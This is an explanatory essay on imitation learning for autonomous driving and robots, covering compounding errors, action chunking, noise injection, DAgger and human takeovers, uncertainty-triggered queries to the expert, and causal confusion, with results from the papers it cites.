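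Changing the policy is generally not enough when the system is unstable without feedback. In such systems, the error can provably double at every step until it reaches a ceiling, for any algorithm and any kind of policy. The simple example above is also unstable, but the tricks work there only because it has so few dimensions. Generally, engineers need different data or some knowledge of the system.

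### Acting several steps at a time

Many robots now use action chunking, in which the policy takes one observation, predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that this prevents copying errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without feedback, even though the robot can't correct its errors between observations.

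Suppose a copy has learned the first expert's response but is controlling system 2. If it reacts at every step, it multiplies the error in y by −2.15 each time, and an error of 1 centimetre grows to 21 metres in ten steps. If it instead plans 30 actions from a single observation, the first correction is still wrong and increases the error to 2.15 centimetres. The rest of the plan contains no corrections, because the copy's model predicts that the first one removed the error. System 2 then shrinks the error by about 5% a step, to half a centimetre by the end of the plan. Reacting less often helps because the copy's reactions enlarge the error.

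Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the total error in control is at most a constant multiple of the copying error on the expert's recordings, whatever the horizon. The chunks usually needn't be very long, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The policy must also be consistent with some stable model of the system, though that model may be wrong, as it is in the example. Finally, the policy must carry out more than the first action of each predicted sequence before looking again.

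Their experiments support both the result and its main condition. Carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate of a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool. A low-level controller moved the arm to each position the network requested, which made the system stable without feedback from the network. Chunking severely hurt performance in HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure that has no such controller.

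In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (August 2026), Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues argue that long chunks help mainly for a different reason. Most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames, while human demonstrators remember what they were doing. If a person pauses for a second before inserting a part, a policy copying them can't tell from two frames how long it has been pausing. It may hover indefinitely, or switch back and forth between two sensible approaches. Carrying out a long chunk commits it to one approach.

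To test this, they trained policies that saw two frames and predicted 15 actions, then varied how many actions the robot carried out before looking again. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best on all four simulated tasks. With demonstrations from programs or policies that used only what the copy could also see, success was highest when the robot looked again after every action or nearly so. When they added pauses and hidden plans to the program's behavior on a furniture assembly task, carrying out more actions before looking was once more an advantage.

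Compounding errors still mattered when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations of the furniture task, even the copy of the memoryless program did best when it carried out four actions at a time. With 200 or more, this advantage largely disappeared. This may explain part of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues, who trained on 50 or 100 demonstrations of the tool task and found that longer chunks helped even though their expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that keeping only the successful runs of an imperfect expert can make its behavior appear to depend on the past. They directly compared memory and compounding errors as explanations on only one task, so the evidence that memory matters more is suggestive but not general.

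Another option is to give the policy a longer memory. With 1,000 demonstrations of the furniture task, generated by a program that paused and followed hidden plans, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best policy with two frames carried out six actions at a time and reached 90.6%. On a real robot tipping a single pill out of a bottle, a policy with eight frames and two-action chunks succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 of 20 for one with two frames and eight-action chunks. These differences are small, especially with only 20 attempts, but they suggest that a robot can react quickly without losing performance.

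*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), also from August, reports that policies without explicit chunking can match those with it, both in simulation and on real robots, and exceed them in many settings. This is good news for driving, where chunking is much riskier than on a workbench. Some leading robot systems act for half a second to a second without using new sensor data. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car would travel 7 to 14 metres in that time, unable to respond to a pedestrian who steps out.

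### Adding noise while the expert drives

Chunking doesn't help when the system needs constant correction, so the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues analyze a simple way to change them. At each step the expert chooses an action, the machine adds a small random amount to it before carrying it out, and the expert responds to the result. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small errors.

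The recording must contain the action the expert chose, not the disturbed action that the machine carried out. If the expert steers 2 degrees left and the noise adds 1 degree, the copy should learn to steer 2 degrees left, not 3. In HalfCheetah, training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic at a noise level where training on the chosen actions improved performance. Some of the recordings should also have no added noise, because the disturbances shift the average path and a copy trained only on disturbed runs may not learn the normal path accurately.

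For systems that are smooth and stable under the expert's control, Zhang and colleagues prove that a half-and-half mixture prevents exponential growth. The squared error in control is at most proportional to

H × (squared copying error on the mixture) / (noise level)²

This holds up to a maximum noise level that depends on how smooth the system and the expert are. Within that limit, more noise gives a better guarantee.

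Copying errors and the noise both enter the system through the actions, so the noise causes the largest deviations in the directions where copying errors would grow fastest. Examples of the expert recovering are most needed for those deviations, so the noise doesn't have to push the system in every direction.

With strong enough noise in the recordings, plain cloning in HalfCheetah did about as well as more elaborate methods such as DAgger, which repeatedly collects the expert's choice of action in states the copy has reached. The noisy recordings needed only one round of data collection, and the expert never had to see the copy act.

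The shifted camera images that Pomerleau and NVIDIA used serve the same purpose as added noise while keeping the real car on course. However, they rely on an engineer's formula for the correction, rather than on a driver who may also slow down or check the next lane.

### Which assumptions a car meets

A car meets some of the conditions for the horizon-free result. It normally uses one network for the whole drive, and a reward of 1 for a drive without injuries is bounded however long the drive lasts. But the most important obstacle is that steering and speed are continuous. Human drivers are also not deterministic, and nobody can confirm that a network could represent a driver's policy exactly, especially when the driver relies on sounds and memories that the network lacks.

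The exponential result doesn't apply directly either, because it assumes that the learning algorithm has no information about how the system responds. Engineers know quite accurately how a car responds to steering and braking. They can use this to calculate corrections, as Pomerleau and NVIDIA did, or to check whether the car is stable under the copy's control. They know much less about how other road users respond. If the copy hesitates at a junction where the expert would have gone, other drivers may hesitate too, or pull out in front of it, and no recording of the expert shows what to do next.

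A car's position in its lane is stable only with feedback, such as an attentive driver's steering corrections. If the car points 1 degree away from the direction of the road at 50 kilometres an hour and nobody corrects the steering, it drifts sideways by 24 centimetres every second. The error grows steadily rather than exponentially, but it doesn't die out, so the proof in favor of chunking doesn't cover a network that sets the steering angle directly. A network that chooses a path fixed on a map, with a conventional controller to follow it, is more like the robot arm, because the controller corrects deviations from the path, though not errors in the path itself.

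The proof for added noise fits lane keeping better, since it requires stability only under the expert's control. However, it assumes smooth behavior, which is reasonable on an open road but not in front of an obstacle that some drivers pass on the left and others on the right. Adding noise would also mean disturbing the steering of a real car while a person drives it. Small disturbances may be acceptable on a test track, but near cyclists they would add a risk to data collection that imitation otherwise largely avoids.

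When disturbances are small, the recordings also show only small recoveries. A driver who corrects a 20-centimetre drift a thousand times hasn't shown how to handle a skid. The guarantee doesn't reflect this limitation well, because Zhang and colleagues measure the average squared distance between the copy's run and the expert's, and cap the error at each step at a fixed value. The cap keeps a few extreme runs from dominating the average. Under that measure, a rare crash counts little more than an equally rare run in which the car stays moderately off course for the same length of time. To give the crash more weight, engineers would have to specify how much worse it is.

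## Getting the expert's help where the copy goes wrong

Nobody knows beforehand which recoveries a copy will need. Engineers can find out by letting the copy drive and asking the expert about the situations it gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

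1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first copy on the recordings.
2. The copy drives. For every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
3. The engineers add these states and the expert's actions to all the earlier data.
4. They train a new copy on everything and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, they keep the copy that does best in validation.

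The expert can make some of the driving decisions in early rounds, because a poor copy gets into states that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. Cloning didn't improve with more laps of human driving because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger and one new lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned Mario that ended up right against one often stayed there. DAgger's early copies got stuck too, but the program labelled those positions with the action it would take, and later copies learned to get free.

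### The price of one wrong action

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much loss a single mistake adds if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let μ be the largest such loss, and let e now be the share of decisions on which the copy and the expert disagree, measured on the copy's drives rather than the expert's.

Imagine a series of drives in which the copy makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. At t = 0 the expert drives all the way, and at t = H the copy does. Raising t by one gives the copy one more decision before the expert takes over. This costs nothing if the copy agrees with the expert and at most μ if it doesn't. Adding up all H changes gives

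J(πᴱ) − J(π̂) ≤ μ × H × e

If the expert can always get back to normal driving within five seconds, μ is at most 50 points under the crude reward. For a copy that disagrees once in 100,000 decisions, this lowers the limit on the gap from 360 points to 3.

This improvement disappears when one mistake can cause a crash. Suppose the reward is 1 for a drive without injuries and 0 otherwise. A mistake that makes an injury unavoidable has μ = 1, and the formula allows injuries in six more drives in every hundred, as it did for cloning. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case μ grows with the horizon and the method loses its advantage over cloning.

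A single dangerous state can make μ large, because μ is a maximum. An attentive driver can undo a tenth of a second of bad steering almost anywhere. But at 50 kilometres an hour a car covers 1.4 metres in that time, and if a child runs into the road, that distance may determine whether even the best driver can stop in time. The car that drives off a cliff and then imitates the expert perfectly is another example, with a very small e and an enormous μ.

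The guarantee also assumes that some policy can imitate the expert well in all the states that the successive copies reach. The number of rounds the guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to μ × H, which is 300,000 in the example. Training on the games took far fewer rounds, so the formula is a poor guide to how long training takes.

### Does asking beat recording?

For a deterministic expert, n drives and N candidate policies, Foster and colleagues compare the two guarantees. Leaving out constants, they are

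log-loss cloning: R × log N / n

DAgger: μ × H × log N / n

In the ten-minute drive, R is 6,000 and μ × H is 300,000, so DAgger's guarantee is 50 times weaker. DAgger may still drive better, since both formulas give only upper limits. But Foster and colleagues prove that no method of querying the expert can improve on log-loss cloning in general. They construct tasks with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which a wrong action loses only one point. Every method, with or without queries, has an average gap of at least a constant times H/n on at least one of these tasks.

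For example, suppose one drive in 10,000 takes place entirely on an island with its own traffic rules, where each wrong decision loses a point and has no later effect. After 10,000 drives, there is a 37% chance that the car has never been to the island, whether the expert or the copy was driving. If it hasn't, the expert has had no chance to help with the island's rules, and the copy may lose a point at every step of its first drive there.

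The theorem covers copies that can represent the expert's policy exactly, and it doesn't rule out benefits for particular kinds of policy. Foster and colleagues expect querying to help in practice and identify several ways it could:

- If a policy has separate parameters for each step, μ replaces R in the guarantee.
- The expert's behavior may be hard to predict while its corrections are easy to learn. A driver may choose a lane at a toll plaza on a whim, but steering from any lane to the exit is simple. Cloning has to learn the whim, whereas a copy with access to the expert can learn the correction.
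- The expert may also be able to tell the copy how much worse each alternative action would be. In their example, this information helps only if the copy can visit the states where it matters.
- The copy could deliberately visit a state that the expert avoids but where the expert's answer would settle which policy it follows. DAgger doesn't look for such states.

They describe their examples as somewhat contrived. The comparison also depends on what is counted. Foster and colleagues count drives, and labelling a ten-minute drive takes 6,000 answers. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts individual answers and has the expert label one sampled state at a time. By that measure, querying provably beats cloning when μ is low. This approach suits a simulator, where extra drives are easy to run and the expert's time is scarce. On a road, the main drawback is the extra driving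 by an unfinished copy, and neither analysis counts crashes during training.

### Steering without feeling the car

DAgger is riskier with a real car than in a game, where a fallen kart goes back on the track, because it puts a half-trained copy in control. It also asks a person to turn a steering wheel that has no effect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why this produces poor labels: people steer by sensing how the car responds, and here it doesn't respond to them. If control instead switches at random between the person and the copy, the steering seems to lag. People then tend to overcorrect, much as pilots can make an aircraft oscillate by fighting its movements.

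Human-gated DAgger instead lets the person decide when to take over. The copy drives until the person judges that the car is entering an unsafe state. The person then drives it back to safety and presses a button to return control. Only the person's actions during these takeovers go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The person teaching the copy could see the simulated cars, and a separate safety driver monitored the vehicle. Over about a kilometre of testing, the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the human-gated policy did neither. The researchers warn that there is too little data for firm conclusions, and a kilometre is only an eighth of the ten-minute drive. They could test more in simulation, where DAgger became less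 stable in later rounds as the copy took over more of the driving. They suspect that the person's labels were getting worse.

Human gating relies on the person to prevent every accident during training, so Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable where people can't recognize danger and react quickly. That rules out cases like the child running into the road, where μ is also largest.

### What a takeover reveals

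Human-gated DAgger discards everything the copy does between takeovers. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) point out that an expert who watches without intervening has accepted the copy's driving as good enough. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, learns a score for each action in each state, with lower scores for better actions. Actions the expert let pass should score below a threshold, and actions just before a takeover should score above it. During a takeover, the expert's action should score lower than every alternative.

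They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short paths. The car learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute. In the longer journal version, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, report how much data each method needed before the car consistently made a right turn without a collision:

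| Method | Samples from the expert | All samples | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Not achieved with 1,680 | Not achieved with 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Human-gated DAgger learned to avoid collisions with less data, but its car weaved from side to side because it had learned mostly from abrupt rescues. Spencer and colleagues show theoretically that a copy can imitate the expert's recoveries perfectly and still need rescuing all the time, because nothing in the training data favors avoiding the situations that require a rescue.

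A takeover also depends on someone's standard of acceptable driving. Spencer and colleagues told their expert to base interventions on collision avoidance and jerky steering, two criteria a reward designer might have chosen. In simulation, programs that intervened very readily or only rarely taught the car less than one with a moderate threshold. Inconsistent judgments by the expert limited how good the copy could become. A safety driver on a public road can't choose the threshold that teaches best, because the driver must err on the side of intervening early to protect people nearby.

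Takeovers remain a popular source of training data. *DTCCL* (2025) treats each takeover of an autonomous bus as a particularly valuable example. *TakeAD* (2025) first trains a driving network to imitate an expert's takeovers, then refines it to match the expert's preferences in those situations. *Improving While Deployed* (November 2026) uses imperfect human takeovers. Outside driving, *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) trains mobile robots from live interventions without a reward or any earlier training. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers learning across 96 robots, describes human gating as better suited to human supervision than plain DAgger.

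In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) retrained a two-armed robot while it worked. An operator took over when necessary. The system recorded whether the operator or the policy had chosen each action, and trained the policy on both kinds, labelled by source. During testing, the robot ran in "human" mode. A new version of the policy was ready after every five successful attempts, and training for each task took less than an hour. The tasks were inserting a screwdriver bit, folding a towel, hanging up a towel and packing a chain into a box.

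In 20 unaided attempts per task, the retrained robot did better than the original policy and better than one trained on the same amount of extra demonstrations. It did about as well as a robot retrained only once, after the operator's takeovers had been collected under a fixed policy. This suggests that the benefit came mostly from where the new data were collected, and that repeated rounds mainly made it available sooner. The system also discarded every failed attempt. That is reasonable for towels, but engineers working on a car most need to learn from its worst failures.

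### Pushing the expert toward danger

Takeovers put the copy in control before it is ready. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the expert in control and making the expert's drive more dangerous. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) adds a disturbance to the expert's actions, as the noise method in the previous section does, but chooses the disturbance to push the system toward the nearest disaster.

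The designer first lists the failure states, such as contact with an obstacle. For every state, a program then calculates how close the robot would come to failure if it steered as safely as possible against the worst disturbance of a given size. During recording, the disturbance pushes the robot towards states where this margin is smaller. The strength of the push varies at random up to a maximum. The recording keeps the action the expert chose, as it does with random noise.

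In a test with a small quadrotor, a person flew demonstrations through two arrangements of obstacles. The researchers then flew each policy five times in each of four arrangements, two of them new. The cloned policy crashed in 11 of 20 flights and the SAFE-GIL policy in none. This is good evidence that SAFE-GIL improves on cloning but weak evidence that it is safe, because zero crashes in 20 flights is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%. With a simulated wheeled robot, several kinds of random noise failed to improve safety, which suggests that the direction of the push matters.

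Stronger pushes made the wheeled robot safer but less efficient. As the maximum push rose from 20% to 60% of the robot's steering range, collisions fell from 19% of runs to 7%, while the cost of the safe runs rose by 6%. If the pushes are too strong, even the expert can't recover. Ciftci and colleagues also need a model of how the robot moves and a definition of failure, so the designer again has to specify part of what the demonstrations were supposed to supply. The obvious ways to try this with a car are in a simulator or on an empty track with simulated obstacles, since steering a real driver towards real cyclists would be unacceptably dangerous.

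### A copy that asks when it is unsure

All the methods so far rely on a person to notice danger or a designer to define it. Control could instead pass to the expert whenever the copy's prediction of the expert's action is uncertain. Kelly and colleagues explored a simple version of this idea by training several networks and measuring how much their outputs differed. They set a threshold from the differences recorded when people took over. In simulation, cars that started in states below the threshold had about a twelfth as many collisions per metre as cars that started above it.

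Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove guarantees for a stricter rule. Earlier theory assumed that the task restarts, as if a crashed car were always replaced. Their setting has no restarts, and learning never stops.

The copy begins with a list of possible experts, each with a prior weight. Whenever the real expert acts, candidates that predicted the action well gain weight. The copy takes a candidate seriously if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the more probable ones, where α is a small number set by the designer. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any serious candidate gives. With two serious candidates, this might look as follows:

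| | Brake | Coast | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Copy acts alone | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.70. With the remaining probability of 0.30, the copy asks the expert to choose the action. It never accelerates on its own here, because one serious candidate gives accelerating a probability of zero.

Let w be the prior weight of the true expert. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true expert stays among the serious candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also limit how often the copy asks. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and K is the number of possible actions, then

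E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ K × (24/w + 12) / α³

The probability of asking must therefore shrink towards zero, but the total number of questions may still be infinite, for example if θₜ = 1/√t.

The limit is extremely loose. With three actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the right-hand side is about 7 × 10¹⁹, so a copy making ten decisions a second could ask for help at every step for more than 200 billion years without exceeding it. In practice, the copy can ask far less often. In a toy example, a copy learned a travel agent's restaurant choices for three clients, starting with about half a million candidates. It asked an average of 487 times in roughly 12,000 requests, and no client left because of bad recommendations in any of the 20 runs.

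The result most relevant to safety limits how much more likely the copy can make events that would be unlikely if the expert acted throughout. While the true expert remains a serious candidate, the copy alone chooses any action with at most the expert's probability. Asking for help, which happens with probability θₜ, adds at most θₜ times the expert's probability, so each step can make an action at most 1 + θₜ times as likely as under the expert. These factors multiply over a run. If the probabilities of asking add up to 1, no event becomes more than about 2.7 times as likely. If they add up to 100, the same reasoning allows a factor of about 10⁴³, so the result limits danger only if asking is also limited.

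Cohen and colleagues combine the two into a limit on the probability of any event within t steps. Writing S for the right-hand side of the formula above and p for the event's probability under the expert, and leaving out smaller terms, it is

t² × S / [log(t² × S / p)]³

This bound tends to zero as p does, for any event, however bad. Unlike the guarantees for cloning, it doesn't depend on the range of a reward. But it shrinks very slowly because of the logarithm. For a ten-minute drive and the values above, it drops below 100% only if p is less than one divided by a number with hundreds of millions of digits. It therefore provides no useful limit on an event with a probability of one in 18 million, roughly the rate of road deaths per drive.

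The proofs also assume that the true expert is on the list of candidates, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. The designer has to choose α without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating w. The result about unlikely events also requires that an action has the same effect whether the copy or the expert chose it.

That last condition is easier to meet for a travel agent, who can answer a question an hour later, than for a driver, who would have to respond within a tenth of a second. Control can also switch at every step under this rule, and that kind of switching made people steer badly in DAgger.

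## What demonstrations leave out

A learned policy that asks for help still learns only from the expert's actions and the sensor data. Recordings of good driving contain almost no crashes and don't show which of the many things in view made the driver brake. They also omit whatever the sensors missed and include the driver's bad habits. Copying the driver more accurately doesn't solve these problems.

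### Crashes that nobody demonstrated

At the self-driving company Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a network on about 60 days of continuous expert driving, 20 times the 72 hours NVIDIA had used two years earlier. A separate perception system made the task easier by turning camera and laser data into a simple overhead picture of the scene, with lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, the intended route and a box for each road user. The network predicted the car's position at ten points over the next two seconds, and a conventional controller worked out the steering and acceleration.

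With copying alone, the car still got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them on narrow streets. Compounding error was part of the cause, so the team altered some of the recorded paths. They moved the middle of a path by up to half a metre, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original end point. Like Pomerleau's shifted images, the altered paths show how to return to the lane. Some also hit another vehicle or leave the road, and the team kept these on purpose.

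To teach the network that such paths are bad, the team added penalties to the training loss. For each future moment, the network gives a probability B(x, y) that the car will cover each pixel of the picture. Let O(x, y) be 1 where there is another road user and 0 elsewhere. The collision loss is

L_collision = average over all pixels of B(x, y) × O(x, y)

If the network predicts a probability of 0.8 that the vehicle will cover each of 50 pixels of a parked van, an area of two square metres, those pixels add 40 to the sum that is averaged to get the loss. They add nothing if the path clears the van. A similar loss penalizes covering pixels that are not road.

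The collision loss has little effect on unaltered recordings. Once the network predicts roughly what the expert did, its path no longer overlaps anything, because the expert's path didn't. The artificial collisions keep the loss active throughout training. But they also create a conflict, since the copying loss still trains the network to follow the path that hits the van. The team tried two ways to weaken the copying loss, which gave five models in all:

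| Model | Training | Passing a parked car | Returning to the lane on a curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Copying only | Collided in about half the runs and sometimes got stuck | Never |
| M1 | M0 plus altered paths | Collided in about half | Half the runs |
| M2 | M1 plus the added losses | Collided in about half | Half the runs |
| M3 | M2 with half the weight on copying | Collided in about half | Every run |
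| M4 | M2 with the copying loss switched off for a random half of the examples | Collided in 10% | Every run |

Each test had only 20 variations, but these differences are large enough to be meaningful. In some variations the car approached the parked vehicle so fast that perhaps no driver could have passed it safely. All five models handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following well. M3 did better than M4 when coming up very fast behind a slow car, where M4 twice tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road.

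On 10,000 held-out examples of expert driving, M0 predicted the recorded path more accurately than M4, although it drove much worse. Training M4 to avoid collisions made it copy the expert less accurately, and a test on safe recordings measures only that loss. On altered paths, M0 was less accurate than M1. M4 later drove a real car through turns and stop signs, though Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planners.

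Another 60 days of good driving would have added few crashes or none to the data. The remedy combined different data with an explicit rule that the car should not overlap other road users. The rule has the same kind of flaw as hand-written rewards, because its penalty grows with the area of overlap. A pedestrian half a metre across covers only about six pixels, so the penalty for scraping two square metres of a van is about eight times the penalty for running a person over.

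Extra demonstrations can also come from other drivers. While the expert waits at a red light, the car's sensors record other vehicles turning and changing lanes. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) used these vehicles' paths as extra demonstrations, favoring the ones that turned most. With a tenth of the original data plus the extra paths, the planner drove about as well as it did with the full data set and collided less. The gains depended on the settings, and in one test with 1,000 scenarios, the score for avoiding collisions rose from 83.0 to 85.9 while the score for staying on the road fell from 92.5 to 83.0. The method mostly adds rare maneuvers rather than crashes, because the surrounding drivers rarely crash either.

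### Braking because the car was already braking

Causal confusion occurs when a network trained to imitate an expert relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A second network that can't see the dashboard has less information but drives better.

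Testing the copy on held-out recordings won't expose the mistake, because the light predicts braking there too. In the video game Pong, de Haan and colleagues displayed the player's previous action as a number on the screen. Copies trained with the number predicted held-out moves better than copies trained without it, but they played worse. An earlier experiment that they cite, in a realistic driving simulator, had the same pattern:

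| Input to the copy | Prediction error on recordings | Distance driven | Takeovers | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The number of collisions varied widely between runs, but all three measures of driving favor the copy with less information.

Past positions are harmful because they reveal the driver's last action, which the driver usually repeats. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a recorded car waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 30 seconds. At ten decisions a second, a copy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong in one decision out of 600, so it agrees with the driver 99.8% of the time. On a real road, however, it would never set off.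 The guarantee for cloning does not rule out any outcome here, because the copy disagrees with the driver once in every drive.

Wen and colleagues looked for this behavior in six simulated control tasks, using copies that received the last two observations. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In every task, the copy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, and for the humanoid the prediction error was almost 40 times smaller. More predictable copies tended to earn less reward, and some copies trained to control a running figure never got it moving.

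Engineers can't prevent this just by leaving past actions out of the input, because a network can infer them from successive images, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) notes that a copycat's error is low on both its training data and new recordings, whereas an ordinary overfitted network does badly on new recordings. More recordings of the same kind are therefore a poor remedy. In the tests by de Haan and colleagues, copies that received the previous action as input needed many more demonstrations to match those that didn't, or never matched them.

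Removing all history is a crude way to remove the shortcut, because some of that history is useful. Sonmez and colleagues used a planner that gets no history of its own car's movements, but a single image doesn't show how fast the other cars are going. The robots that Zeng and colleagues tested also did better with a longer memory.

Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past positions in half of their training examples. Otherwise, they warn, a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, and so never stop when it drives itself. Their final model responded correctly in all 20 scenarios they ran with and without the stop signs, and in all 20 they ran with and without the other vehicles.

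Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal summary of its observations, and trained the policy to make that prediction difficult. The second network also receives the current action, so the policy isn't penalized for keeping information that the two actions share.

Both methods require engineers to know which cue is misleading. De Haan and colleagues tried to find out by experiment. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then searched for the subset that worked best. In one version, the expert says what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. In the other, the researchers let the network act and compare total rewards, which requires the reward function that imitation was meant to avoid. The reward version found the right inputs within tens of attempts on two simple control tasks.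 Asking the expert also worked on those tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it was ineffective on the Atari games.

A driving system released in November 2026 addresses the problem through the order of training. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, the research lab KE:SAI (2026) identifies two inputs that a network can use as shortcuts. (The work is separate from the 2018 paper of the same title by Kendall and colleagues.) The first is the car's own speed. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a network can predict future speed well by assuming that the current speed will continue, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The second is a set of three target points that mark the route 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. Steering toward these points is easier than interpreting the image, so a network can learn to follow them even when one lies off the road.

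KE:SAI adds the two inputs only after the network has learned to do without them:

1. The network learns to recognize roads and objects from camera images.
2. A planner joins it and learns to drive, with access to the car's speed but not to the target points.
3. The planner gets the target points while the part that interprets images stays fixed. Training hides each point 91% of the time, so in 0.91³, or 75%, of the examples the planner sees none of them.

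The network also gets a camera image from one second earlier, which provides information about motion. Introducing the target points last worked better than providing them from the start, with the same amount of computing. The system learned from about 1,800 hours of public recordings and scored higher in one simulator than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which had learned from 80,000 hours. The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training order, but it does show that a much larger data set doesn't guarantee a higher score.

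In one case, no amount of data can help. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, leave a robot's existing policy unchanged and train a small network to correct it. When a person takes over, the small network learns the difference between the person's action and the policy's:

correction = person's action − policy's action

If the policy turns a joint 5 degrees and the person turns it 2, the correction is −3. If the small network also receives the policy's action as an input, it can subtract the 5 exactly, but it still has to produce the person's 2 from the camera images. It is then learning the whole task again from a few takeovers, instead of learning where the policy goes wrong. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction with this input has the same solutions as learning the task from scratch, however much data there is,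 so they withhold the policy's action from the small network. With two hours of human data, the robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10% to 53%.

Causal confusion has been called "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem" because each case has needed its own repair. The general remedy is to collect the expert's answers in situations that the copy reaches, as DAgger does. In those situations, the car may be moving fast while the expert says to brake, so speed no longer reliably predicts the expert's action. Collecting these answers takes expert time and carries risk, as the previous section described.

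### Information that never reached the recording

In causal confusion, the recording contains the right cue, but the copy uses another one. Sometimes the recording lacks the right cue, such as a siren that a copy without a microphone can't detect. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives car horns and screeching tires as further examples. Statisticians call such a missing influence a hidden confounder if it affects both the driver's action and the outcome.

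*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* has a simple numerical case, in which a drone films a highway from above and can't see the cars' tail lights. Suppose the car ahead brakes half the time. The driver behind sees its lights, accelerates only when it isn't braking, and earns 1 point for each correct choice. A copy trained on the footage learns only that drivers accelerate half the time, so it accelerates at random. Its average score is

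0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

while the driver's is 1. More footage would only measure the 50% more precisely.

When the danger is rare, the copy scores higher but is no safer. If the car ahead brakes 1% of the time, a copy that brakes at random 1% of the time is right in 0.99² + 0.01², or 98%, of cases. But it still fails to brake 99% of the times it should. A real copy would do better because it could respond once the gap to the car ahead started to shrink, but it would react later than the driver did.

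An imperfect substitute for the missing information can make an imitator perform worse. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) simulates a four-legged robot in a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass. The wind disturbs the compass and also pushes the robot around. In the recordings, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns partly because of the wind, so when the wind changes, an imitator that relies on the compass turns into walls. Methods that used every available input almost never reached the goal. The paper's new methods ignore the compass, and they averaged 90% of the expert's success rate across all the tasks.

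Choosing the right inputs didn't eliminate compounding error. Plain cloning without the compass reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze but only 71% in a large one. The new methods did better partly because they also trained in the simulator.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) reports a similar result for a simulated highway, where the weather influenced both the outcome and one of the recorded quantities. A copy that used only the speed of the car ahead matched the expert's distribution of rewards to within 0.002, while one that used both recorded quantities was off by 0.29. In both studies, the researchers knew which quantities influenced which. Recordings alone generally can't show this, so someone who understands the task has to supply that knowledge.

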